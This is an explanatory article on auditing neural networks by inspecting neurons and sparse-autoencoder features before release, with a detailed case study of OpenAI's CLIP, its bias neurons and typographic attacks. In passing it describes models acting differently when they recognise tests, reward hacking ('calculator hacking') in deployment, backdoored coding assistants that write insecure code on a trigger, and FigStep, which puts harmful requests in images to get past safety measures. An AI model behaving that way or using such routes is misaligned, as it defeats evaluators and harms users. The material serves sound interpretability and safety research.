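# Inspecting Neurons to Predict a Model's Failures Before Release

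## Neurons, unwanted associations and the idea of checking a model from the inside

Neuron-level inspection is a way of auditing a trained neural network. An inspector records what each of the network's individual computing units responds to, then searches those descriptions for associations that could do harm once people use the model. The hope is that an auditor could find out before release how the model will fail. Researchers have applied the method to image models, including OpenAI's CLIP, and to the large language models behind chatbots. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. This needs explaining because developers design only the training process. They can do so without understanding the mechanisms that training produces, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic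 Interpretability* (2025) that in almost all cases they don't understand them.

### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight that training has fixed, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The single number that comes out is its activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page, work through a neuron with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01:

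(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666

The nonlinear function in their example is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum on the same inputs is about −3.02, so its activation is 0.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose neurons are in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, also called feed-forward layers. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately.

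An MLP neuron computes its activation *a* from the residual stream using its input weights. It also has a fixed output vector *w*, which is as long as the residual stream. The neuron's contribution is *a·w*, every number in *w* multiplied by *a*, so a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing. The layer adds the sum of its neurons' contributions to the stream. Suppose the three inputs above were the whole residual stream and the neuron's output vector were (0.5, 0, −1). The neuron would contribute (0.333, 0, −0.666), and adding this to the stream would change it from (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.533, 0.4, −0.066).

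Real models differ mainly in size. The 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a residual stream of 768 numbers. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, for a total of 36,864. Many newer models compute *a* by multiplying two weighted sums, but the contribution has the same form, as *Weight Patching* (2026) describes.

Because *w* never changes, an inspector can find which words it favours without running any input. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues did this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). Each word in the model's vocabulary has its own vector *e*. Adding *a*·*w* to the stream multiplies that word's probability by exp(*a* × (*e*·*w*)), before the model rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If *e*·*w* for "coffee" is 1.5, an activation of 0.666 makes "coffee" about 2.7 times as likely before rescaling.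 One output vector in GPT-2 has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top words. The calculation covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output. Later layers also read the stream and may amplify or cancel that effect.

### The terms an inspector uses

To find out what a neuron responds to, an inspector runs a large collection of text or images through the model and keeps the inputs that activate the neuron most. These inputs are the neuron's *exemplars*. For a neuron in an image model, they might be forty photographs, nearly all showing snow. A *label* is a short description of what a neuron responds to or contributes, which in this example would be "snow".

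Many neurons can't be given a single label because they are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron might respond to both weekday names and cooking instructions. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A layer of 3,000 neurons could then hold 30,000 concepts, if only a few of those concepts occur in any one input.

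If that is right, an inspector may need to look for a pattern across many neurons. A *learned feature* is a direction in a model's activations found by a second model. The second model is usually a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the activations from a small number of active patterns. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one with about 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. The examples that activated one feature most strongly were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers dispute how much learned features improve on neurons, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are just as sparse a basis. The word *unit* covers both neurons and learned features.

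Inspectors look for several kinds of flaw. A *spurious association* is a correlation in the training data that is not a sound basis for the model's output. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write secure code until a certain phrase appears in a request, and insecure code after that. A *planted problem* is a flaw that researchers put into a model on purpose so that they can score a detection method against a known answer. They might train a classifier to label any picture with a yellow sticker in the corner as a bus, then give the model to an inspector who doesn't know about the sticker.

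In *ablation*, the experimenter replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average, then watches the output to learn what the unit does. Zero is simpler, but it can put the network in a state that no real input produces. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment in which removing a single "snow" unit from a scene classifier lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. *Steering* means forcing the activation up or down. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

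A detection method's *recall* is the share of the problems present that it finds, so a method that finds 12 of 20 planted problems has a recall of 60%. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless units, or of sound models, that it flags, so a method that flags 50 of 1,000 harmless units has a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, an inspector of the small GPT-2 would have to rule out more than 1,800 harmless neurons.

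### The gap that behavioural testing leaves

*Behavioural testing* means giving the model inputs and reading its outputs, without looking inside. It is the standard way to evaluate a model before release, and its main weakness is that it can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of twenty tokens. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions every day.

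If a failure occurs on one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries drawn from exactly the traffic the model will meet has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A service handling a billion queries a day would produce the same failure about a thousand times daily. Finding no failures in 1,000 queries is weak evidence of reliability, since the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

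Most test sets are also worse than a random sample of real traffic. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe pre-release evaluations as generally too narrow, unrepresentative of real use and recognisable as tests. A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. They instead take the openings of real, de-identified conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the misbehaviour. When the frequency of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts on the same categories.

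This is an improvement, but it can still miss rare misbehaviour. The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003% of traffic, which at a billion replies a day would be 30,000 a day. The simulation also underestimated "calculator hacking", a known form of reward hacking, by a factor of 21. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, while production had 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, so better engineering may reduce it.

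Statistical methods can use a small test to estimate risk at a larger scale. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given bad output, then extrapolate the trend among the riskiest queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. However, the forecaster has to specify the bad behaviour beforehand, and the method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use. Neither condition holds for a backdoor that nobody suspects and whose trigger nobody has tried.

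Inspecting a model's neurons is attractive because there is a finite number of them. The small GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons however many prompts there are, and a neuron that responds to a trigger is in the network whether or not a tester ever types the trigger. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) argues that looking inside a model therefore allows an open-ended search for flaws. A fixed test set doesn't allow this, and a model with a bad solution may score well on it. For example, a classifier that looks for fingers will do well on test photographs from the same fishermen. Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", but they state that their own results do not show any feature to be useful for safety.

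Inspection is still partly limited by finite inputs, because exemplars come from a dataset. If the dataset never contains a backdoor's trigger, the inspector sees only the other inputs that activate the unit, and the label will describe those. Reading the output vector *w* needs no dataset and shows which words a unit promotes, but it doesn't show when the unit promotes them.

### Three claims behind a prediction

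A label is a long way from a forecast. Before a finding inside a model counts as a prediction about its behaviour in use, an inspector must establish three claims:

1. **Response.** The unit responds to X.
2. **Effect.** The unit's response changes the model's output.
3. **Harm.** The changed output does harm on inputs that users will send.

A *flagged unit* is one whose label suggests an unwanted association but that nobody has tested yet. It is a lead, and any of the three claims may still turn out to be false.

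A plausible label is less accurate than it looks, even as a description of which text activates the neuron. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels under a strict reading, in which the neuron should be active on everything the label covers and on nothing else. They sampled 300 labels from the best-scoring 0.6% of those GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the test strings their labels covered, and the labels covered only half of the strings that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

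Testing whether a neuron affects the output requires an intervention, because a network can encode information in a neuron without using it there. Huang and colleagues describe such a test for a neuron labelled "years". The experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaces the neuron's activation with the one it has on a prompt about another year, and checks whether the answer changes to match. They found no evidence in their experiments that the neurons carried the labelled concepts through to the output.

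Learned features have given clearer results. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that activates on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not on a misspelling in English prose. When they set its activation high on correct code, Claude produced an error message. Setting it far below zero on faulty code made Claude give the output the code would have produced without the bug.

When disturbing a neuron has no effect, the result is harder to interpret than when it has one. Räuker and colleagues note that the result of disturbing one neuron can depend on which others are disturbed at the same time, and that some neurons are redundant. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports a related difficulty with small sets of neurons that detect when a model is making things up. The detection replicates across models and datasets, but more than one set of neurons works. An inspector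 can therefore have a working detector without knowing which neurons produce the behaviour.

Steering cannot show that a feature causes harm in normal use, because it forces activations that ordinary inputs may never produce. Templeton and colleagues got racist text by pushing a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, but they noted that this does not mean the model would write such things when operating normally. They also distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A feature that looks harmful can even help the model refuse a harmful request. When they asked Claude how to synthesise methamphetamine, the feature they estimated to contribute most to the word "cannot" in its refusal was one active on texts about drugs, violence and abuse. An inspector going by labels would surely have flagged it.

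Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the same distinction in *Latent Safety Probes*. They trained two small classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, one to recognise harmful requests and one to predict unsafe replies. On a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the request classifier gave 0.998 and the reply classifier gave 0.069. The model declined, although an auditor who had seen only the first score would have expected an unsafe reply.

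The same study is good evidence that a model's activations can predict its behaviour. Given one prompt that led to an unsafe reply and one that led to a safe reply, the reply classifier scored the unsafe case higher 98.3% of the time on Llama, and 97.3% of the time when both prompts were harmful requests. On three other models, the overall figure was between 88.9% and 93.8%. But Li and colleagues trained the classifier on replies already marked safe or unsafe, so it predicts a kind of failure that had already been observed. It also reads a layer's whole state, whereas a neuron inspector has only one labelled unit.

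Sharkey and colleagues nevertheless defend acting on leads. A method that cannot distinguish units that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it will flag both, so it can still help catch the dangerous ones. This is a fair argument for screening, though someone then has to sort out the false alarms.

Judging which associations are harmful requires facts about users as well as about the network. Suppose an inspector finds a unit in an image classifier that responds to fingers, and shows by ablation that the model relies on it when it answers "fish". In an app for anglers, who photograph their catch in their hands, the shortcut may cause almost no errors. If the same classifier were used to count fish in underwater footage, where there are no hands, it could miss most of the fish.

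## A first full example: OpenAI's inspection of the image model CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) carried out most of the steps of an audit on CLIP. They examined its neurons, found associations that worried them, and used one of their neuron labels to make a testable prediction.

CLIP matches images with text. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image's vector and its own caption's vector, and lowered the similarity with other captions' vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 when their directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

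A user can then sort pictures into any classes they can describe. They type candidate captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the one most similar to the image. The model is hard to test from the outside because anyone can invent a new class after release. Developers have also built CLIP's image encoder into other systems, such as LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, so a flaw in the encoder can spread to them.

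### Reading the neurons

Goh and colleagues focused on RN50x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP. Its image encoder is a convolutional network, in which each neuron repeats the same calculation at every position in the image. The researchers examined the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 neurons.

The researchers used feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation, producing a synthetic picture of what the neuron responds to. They could steer the algorithm towards a theme, such as faces or logos, to show different things the same neuron responds to. They also collected exemplars and fed the model pictures of printed English words to see which words activated each neuron most.

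Many of CLIP's neurons responded both to a thing and to its written name. A "Spider-Man" neuron, for instance, was active on photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero and the word "spider". In a random sample of 50 neurons, the researchers judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic but partly interpretable, and 6% uninterpretable. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. But a later study of CLIP, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, describes every neuron as polysemantic.

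For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues gathered images from the whole range of activations, not just the exemplars, and had a person sort them into categories without knowing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. One neuron was most active on flags, country names and other national symbols from part of Africa. At medium activations, which are much more common, it responded mostly to people's ethnicity. An inspector who had seen only the exemplars would have labelled it a geography neuron and missed what it responds to on most pictures.

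### The associations that worried the researchers

In a post announcing the work, OpenAI singled out three neurons by number:

- Neuron 1895 responds to the Middle East and is associated with terrorism.
- Neuron 395 responds to immigration and to Latin America.
- Neuron 1257 is active on both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

The evidence that these neurons respond as labelled is fairly good. Goh and colleagues describe a "terrorism/Islam" neuron, apparently 1895, that was active on pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also on "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check whether the association went beyond one neuron, they recorded the model's activations on a picture of each word and subtracted the average over 10,000 words, which removes whatever all pictures of black text on white have in common. The result for "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the result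 for "Muslims", and only words containing "terror" were more similar to "Terrorist".

To establish an effect, an inspector has to know how CLIP uses the neuron when it compares an image with a caption. Goh and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this by ignoring where things are in the picture:

score = (*x* · *Wt*) / (|*x*| |*t*|)

Here *x* is the list of neuron activations for the image, *t* is the caption's vector, *W* is a matrix fixed by training, and the bars stand for a vector's length. The product *Wt* contains one weight for each neuron. If a neuron's weight for a caption is 0.5 and its activation is 3, it adds 1.5 to the top of the fraction. An inspector can therefore work out which captions a neuron makes the model more likely to choose.

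The researchers applied the formula to captions about emotions and found more unwanted associations. The caption for "accepted" drew on a neuron for LGBT symbols, "confident" on one for overweight people, and "pressured" on one for Asian culture. To check the formula, they took the most heavily weighted neuron for each emotion they presented, raised its activation on a blank image, and confirmed that the score for that emotion rose. This is steering, and it gives evidence of an effect only for the top neuron in each case. They don't describe testing the three numbered neurons this way.

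The researchers treated the neurons only as a warning sign, not as proof of prejudice. OpenAI expected many biased behaviours to be difficult to anticipate, but thought interpretability tools might help practitioners "preempt potential problems" by finding some of the associations ahead of time.

### A prediction about writing on objects

Neuron 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, activates on piggy banks, dollar signs, and the words "price" and "cheap". If CLIP relies on this neuron to recognise piggy banks, then writing dollar signs on something else should make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI tried this on a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. The researchers named the method a *typographic attack*.

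To measure how often such attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and printed the attack text at the same eight places on each one. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations chose a class for each photograph, and was right on 74.2% of them before the text was added. An attack counted as a success if it changed the classifier's top choice to the target class.

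| Text added | Target class | How the researchers found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | reading neurons | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | trying class names | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | reading neurons | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | reading neurons | 7.0% | 36.4% |

So the prediction from the finance neuron was right, although the dollar signs did not work on most photographs. The table also allows a rough comparison with a method that doesn't require inspecting neurons. The researchers tried the ImageNet class names and kept the short ones that worked as attacks by themselves, including "shark", "pizza" and "iPod". That search could not have found "trash", "meow" or the dollar signs, since none of these is a class name. A search through a whole dictionary might have found the two words.

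According to the paper's author contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that the model was learning to read. He proposed typographic attacks once it was clear that CLIP was using text to classify images. Inspecting neurons then helped the team choose which text to write, but it shouldn't be credited with discovering the weakness.

The first of the three claims in the previous section holds for neuron 1330, which responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. The experiment supports the second claim less directly. It shows that dollar signs change the output, but they must activate other neurons too, and the study doesn't include a test that repeats the attack with neuron 1330 ablated. This gap may not matter much to an auditor, because the label suggested an input that made the model fail, whichever neurons were responsible. Harm also depends on somebody putting the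 text in the picture, which people would have a reason to do if a website used CLIP to block forbidden pictures.

### The same weakness in newer models

Typographic attacks still work on many models. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They made a clean version of each photograph by covering the word with the note's colour. The model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

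Across 99 models of CLIP's type, the notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. OpenAI's original models did much worse than that. RN50x4, the version that Goh and colleagues inspected, fell from 98.2% to 32.9%, which means that it usually chose the word. Chatbots that accept images varied widely:

| Model | Accuracy without writing | Accuracy with writing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
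| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The LLaVA models use an image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP that is itself very easy to fool. Westerhoff and colleagues think a larger language model can partly make up for a weak encoder, which would explain why the bigger systems did better. The newest model in their test dates from May 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

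Training data may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders of one design trained on different datasets, accuracy under attack ranged from 68% to 92%. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues pasted text and graphics from the web onto pictures and found that curating the training data made very little difference. They also found that graphics without text can mislead a model.

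The attacks have also become more varied. *QuISE* (2026) describes methods in which the text in the picture is an instruction. One of them, FigStep, turns a harmful request into an image of text to get past safety measures that work on typed requests. This attack is very different from the one that made CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank, and nobody could have predicted it by inspecting the finance neuron.

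Researchers have since found some of the components responsible. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, looked for the parts of attention layers, called heads, that concentrate on written text. Weakening or ablating those heads helped CLIP models classify objects under attack and helped several current chatbots answer questions about the attacked pictures. *Dyslexify* (2025) had earlier defended CLIP by locating and suppressing the components behind its sensitivity to text. This kind of causal evidence is missing for neuron 1330. Liu and colleagues studied transformer encoders, but RN50x4 is a convolutional network, so their result does not establish what neuron 1330 does.

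### Bias neurons and behavioural audits

The three numbered neurons suggest specific harms, and several teams have tested CLIP's behaviour for harms of this kind. OpenAI's own test is the closest match for neuron 1257. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) asked a CLIP model to classify 10,000 photographs of faces from FairFace, a dataset labelled by race, gender and age. The classes were combinations of race and gender, four non-human classes (including "animal" and "gorilla") and three classes related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

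The model put 14.4% of the Black faces into a non-human class. The next highest rate was 7.6%, for Indian faces, and the rate for East Asian faces was zero. This is a serious harm, and the one an inspector would fear after reading neuron 1257's label.

The same test gives a less clear result for neuron 1895. CLIP gave a crime-related class to 19.7% of Middle Eastern faces, compared with 24.9% of White faces and 24.4% of Indian faces. Someone who knew only the neuron's label might have expected the rate to be highest for Middle Eastern faces. But the classes did not include "terrorist". When Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used that word to retrieve faces from FairFace in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, CLIP returned mostly Middle Eastern men. The label would have been a good guide to how CLIP responds to "terrorist", but not to how it handles crime in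 general.

*Multi-Modal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023) compared photographs of different groups with a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. The word most strongly associated with the Arab photographs was "terrorist". For the Mexican photographs it was "undocumented", with "illegal" also near the top, which fits neuron 395.

OpenAI published its neuron findings before the audits of 2023 and 2024, so its findings on neurons 1895 and 395 were, loosely speaking, correct predictions. But none of these audits traced the behaviour to a neuron. Agarwal and colleagues tested ViT-L/14, a CLIP model with a different design, whose neurons do not correspond one to one with those of RN50x4. To link the behaviour to a neuron, someone would have to ablate neuron 1257 in RN50x4 and check whether the model still assigned Black faces to the non-human classes.

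Without that test, we can't rule out that the neuron and the behaviour only have a common cause. Hamidieh and colleagues found the same stereotypes in a large dataset used to train CLIP models. A model trained on such data could have the neuron but produce the behaviour mainly through other neurons. The label would then still be a useful warning, but removing the neuron would not fix the problem.

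Harm also depends on choices that users make later. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that the model was especially likely to give young people a crime-related or non-human class, so they added the class "child" and ran the test again. For ages 10 to 19, the share of faces given a crime-related or non-human class fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. The model and the photographs were the same in both runs, so each neuron in the image encoder had the same activation for each photograph. Inspecting those neurons could not have predicted the difference, because it came entirely from the list of classes.

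### From a neuron back to the training data

OpenAI published feature visualisations and exemplars for every neuron in RN50x4 in an online catalogue called Microscope, which let outsiders inspect the model too. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) used Microscope to investigate the training data, which OpenAI had not released. The paper pointed to unit 1543, whose catalogue page indicated that OpenAI might not have filtered pornographic images out of the data.

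This inference seems sound. A network is unlikely to develop a neuron for a kind of picture that was rare in its training data, and Goh and colleagues also mention a neuron that mainly detects pornography. In its post about the neurons, OpenAI calls the data a curated subset of the internet. But *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, calls the image-text pairs "unfiltered and uncurated", a description that fits unit 1543 better.

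The first of the three claims, that the unit responds to pornography, is enough to support a conclusion about the training data. The catalogue can't show whether the other two are true.

Birhane and colleagues found a route to harm by testing CLIP's behaviour. The makers of LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million captioned images, had used CLIP to filter out every image-caption pair with a cosine similarity below 0.3. Birhane and colleagues gave CLIP an official photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions they had written. The caption describing her as an astronaut scored 0.28, while the one describing her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. The filter would therefore have dropped the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. No evidence connects this result to unit 1543.

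### The missing San Francisco neuron

When OpenAI's researchers ran their personal photographs through CLIP, the model could often tell that a picture was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. OpenAI reports that the team tried hard to find a San Francisco neuron but never did. The ability also did not seem to break down into neurons for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city".

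Goh and colleagues note that CLIP also represents the vast majority of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons, rather than a neuron for each person. They found individual neurons for a few public figures, including Donald Trump, who had one in every CLIP model they examined. Agarwal and colleagues tested how well CLIP recognises people. Given photographs of celebrities and 1,000 names to choose from, RN50x4 picked the right name 38.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. An inspector who went through the neuron labels one at a time would have badly underestimated this ability, which matters for privacy and surveillance.

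The concepts that have their own neuron also vary between models. Every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom, which seemed to be covered by a neuron for Europe. An inspector who found an "immigration and Latin America" neuron in one version of a model but not in the next could not conclude that the model had stopped associating the two.

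San Francisco poses a problem for the first claim of the three-part test. The model shows the behaviour, but no single neuron is known to respond to the city, so there is no neuron to label, flag or ablate. OpenAI suspected that the model stores the information as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated form. A harmful association stored that way would also be missing from a list of neuron labels.

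## Which units to inspect: neurons or features learned by a second model

Before labelling anything, an auditor has to choose between inspecting the network's own neurons and inspecting features learned by a second model. Learned features might capture knowledge that no one has found in a single neuron. For example, CLIP knows about San Francisco, but OpenAI found no neuron for it. Learned features became the usual choice for language models after 2023, but in 2026 several groups went back to neurons and found them much easier to interpret than most researchers had expected.

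### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The label "cats" would leave out the cars, and even the more accurate "cats or cars" doesn't explain why one neuron responds to both or show what else might activate it.

Superposition offered an explanation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks that had to store more concepts than they had room for. In the simplest arrangement, two concepts share a single number *h*:

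*h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the first concept is present and 0 if not, and *x*₂ does the same for the second. The network recovers the first concept as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). This works perfectly when only one is present. When both are, *h* is 0 and the network recovers neither. If each concept occurs independently in 1% of inputs, exactly one occurs in 1.98% of inputs and both occur in only 0.01%, so storing both in *h* rarely causes an error.

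If a single neuron responded to two concepts, an inspector who identified one would learn almost nothing about the other. The concepts could be completely unrelated, as long as they rarely occurred together.

The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but not how much of it there is in a large language model. A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition either, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains in detail. A commenter on the post imagines someone who has never heard of entropy studying a unit that tracks it. The unit's activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the observer concludes that the unit must be polysemantic, although it tracks a single quantity.

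Early ratings of neurons in language models were also discouraging. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* cites two results from 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

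*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports similar evidence from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It compares the network's neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The neurons gave a less complete account of the network and were harder to interpret.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

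To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Each recording is a list of numbers, *x*. The SAE first turns it into a longer list, *f*, with one number for each feature:

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*x* − *b*<sub>pre</sub>) + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

It then tries to rebuild the original list from the features:

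*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *f* + *b*<sub>pre</sub>

Training sets the two matrices *W* and the two offsets *b*. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction that belongs to one feature, so *x̂* is a weighted sum of directions. Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each recording from only a few of them. The standard version fixes every direction at the same length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once.

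The researchers choose λ, and their choice affects which features the SAE keeps. Suppose an SAE can rebuild a recording from two features at right angles, with activations of 3 and 1, and a reconstruction error of 0.1. Leaving out the weaker feature raises the error to 1.1. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 with both features and 1.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4 with only the stronger one, so the SAE keeps both. If λ is 2, the losses are 8.1 and 7.1, so the SAE drops the weaker feature, whether or not it is important for safety.

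SAEs are also large. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. An SAE with eight features for each of those numbers has 32,768 features and about 268 million weights. SAEs for all 32 layers would have about 8.6 billion weights, more than the model itself. Developers who want to inspect a model throughout its training also have to keep retraining or adapting the SAEs, because the model's activations change.

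### What learned features leave out

An SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly. To see how much the missing part matters, researchers can replace the model's real activations with the rebuilt ones and measure how well the model predicts the next token. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into one layer usually degraded a model to about the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the compute. Using SAEs in several layers at once could degrade the model further.

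This was an extrapolation from scaling curves, which describe how a model's loss falls as developers use more compute to train it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the claim seemed true to him but converting to compute is difficult. He also guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

Even the features an SAE finds can have gaps. Arora and colleagues mention two known problems, splitting and absorption. In splitting, one concept breaks into several narrower features when researchers train a larger SAE. In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might be inactive on "snake" because a snake feature is active instead. An inspector reading the label "words beginning with S" would have no reason to expect the exception.

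Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs were useful in practice and published negative results in March 2025. The task was to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training set. The team compared SAE features with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, while a single SAE feature did much worse. A classifier using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

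SAE features may be useful to auditors even if they don't beat a probe. A probe needs labelled examples of the problem, so someone must already suspect it, whereas an inspector can browse SAE features without knowing what to look for. But the team also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations, and these did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost information about harmful intent, which an inspector could not recover by browsing its features.

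In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress by experiment. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components, but now prefers research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both teams lowered the priority of taking the whole model apart, whichever units one uses, so neither decision is evidence that neurons are better units than learned features.

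### Neurons against SAE features on the same task

Arora and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using Llama 3.1 8B. They asked how many units the model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the next word should be "have", not "has". The researchers ranked the units by their estimated influence on the answer, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations.

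They scored each set of units for faithfulness, using the margin *m* by which the model prefers the correct verb:

faithfulness = (*m*<sub>kept</sub> − *m*<sub>none</sub>) / (*m*<sub>full</sub> − *m*<sub>none</sub>)

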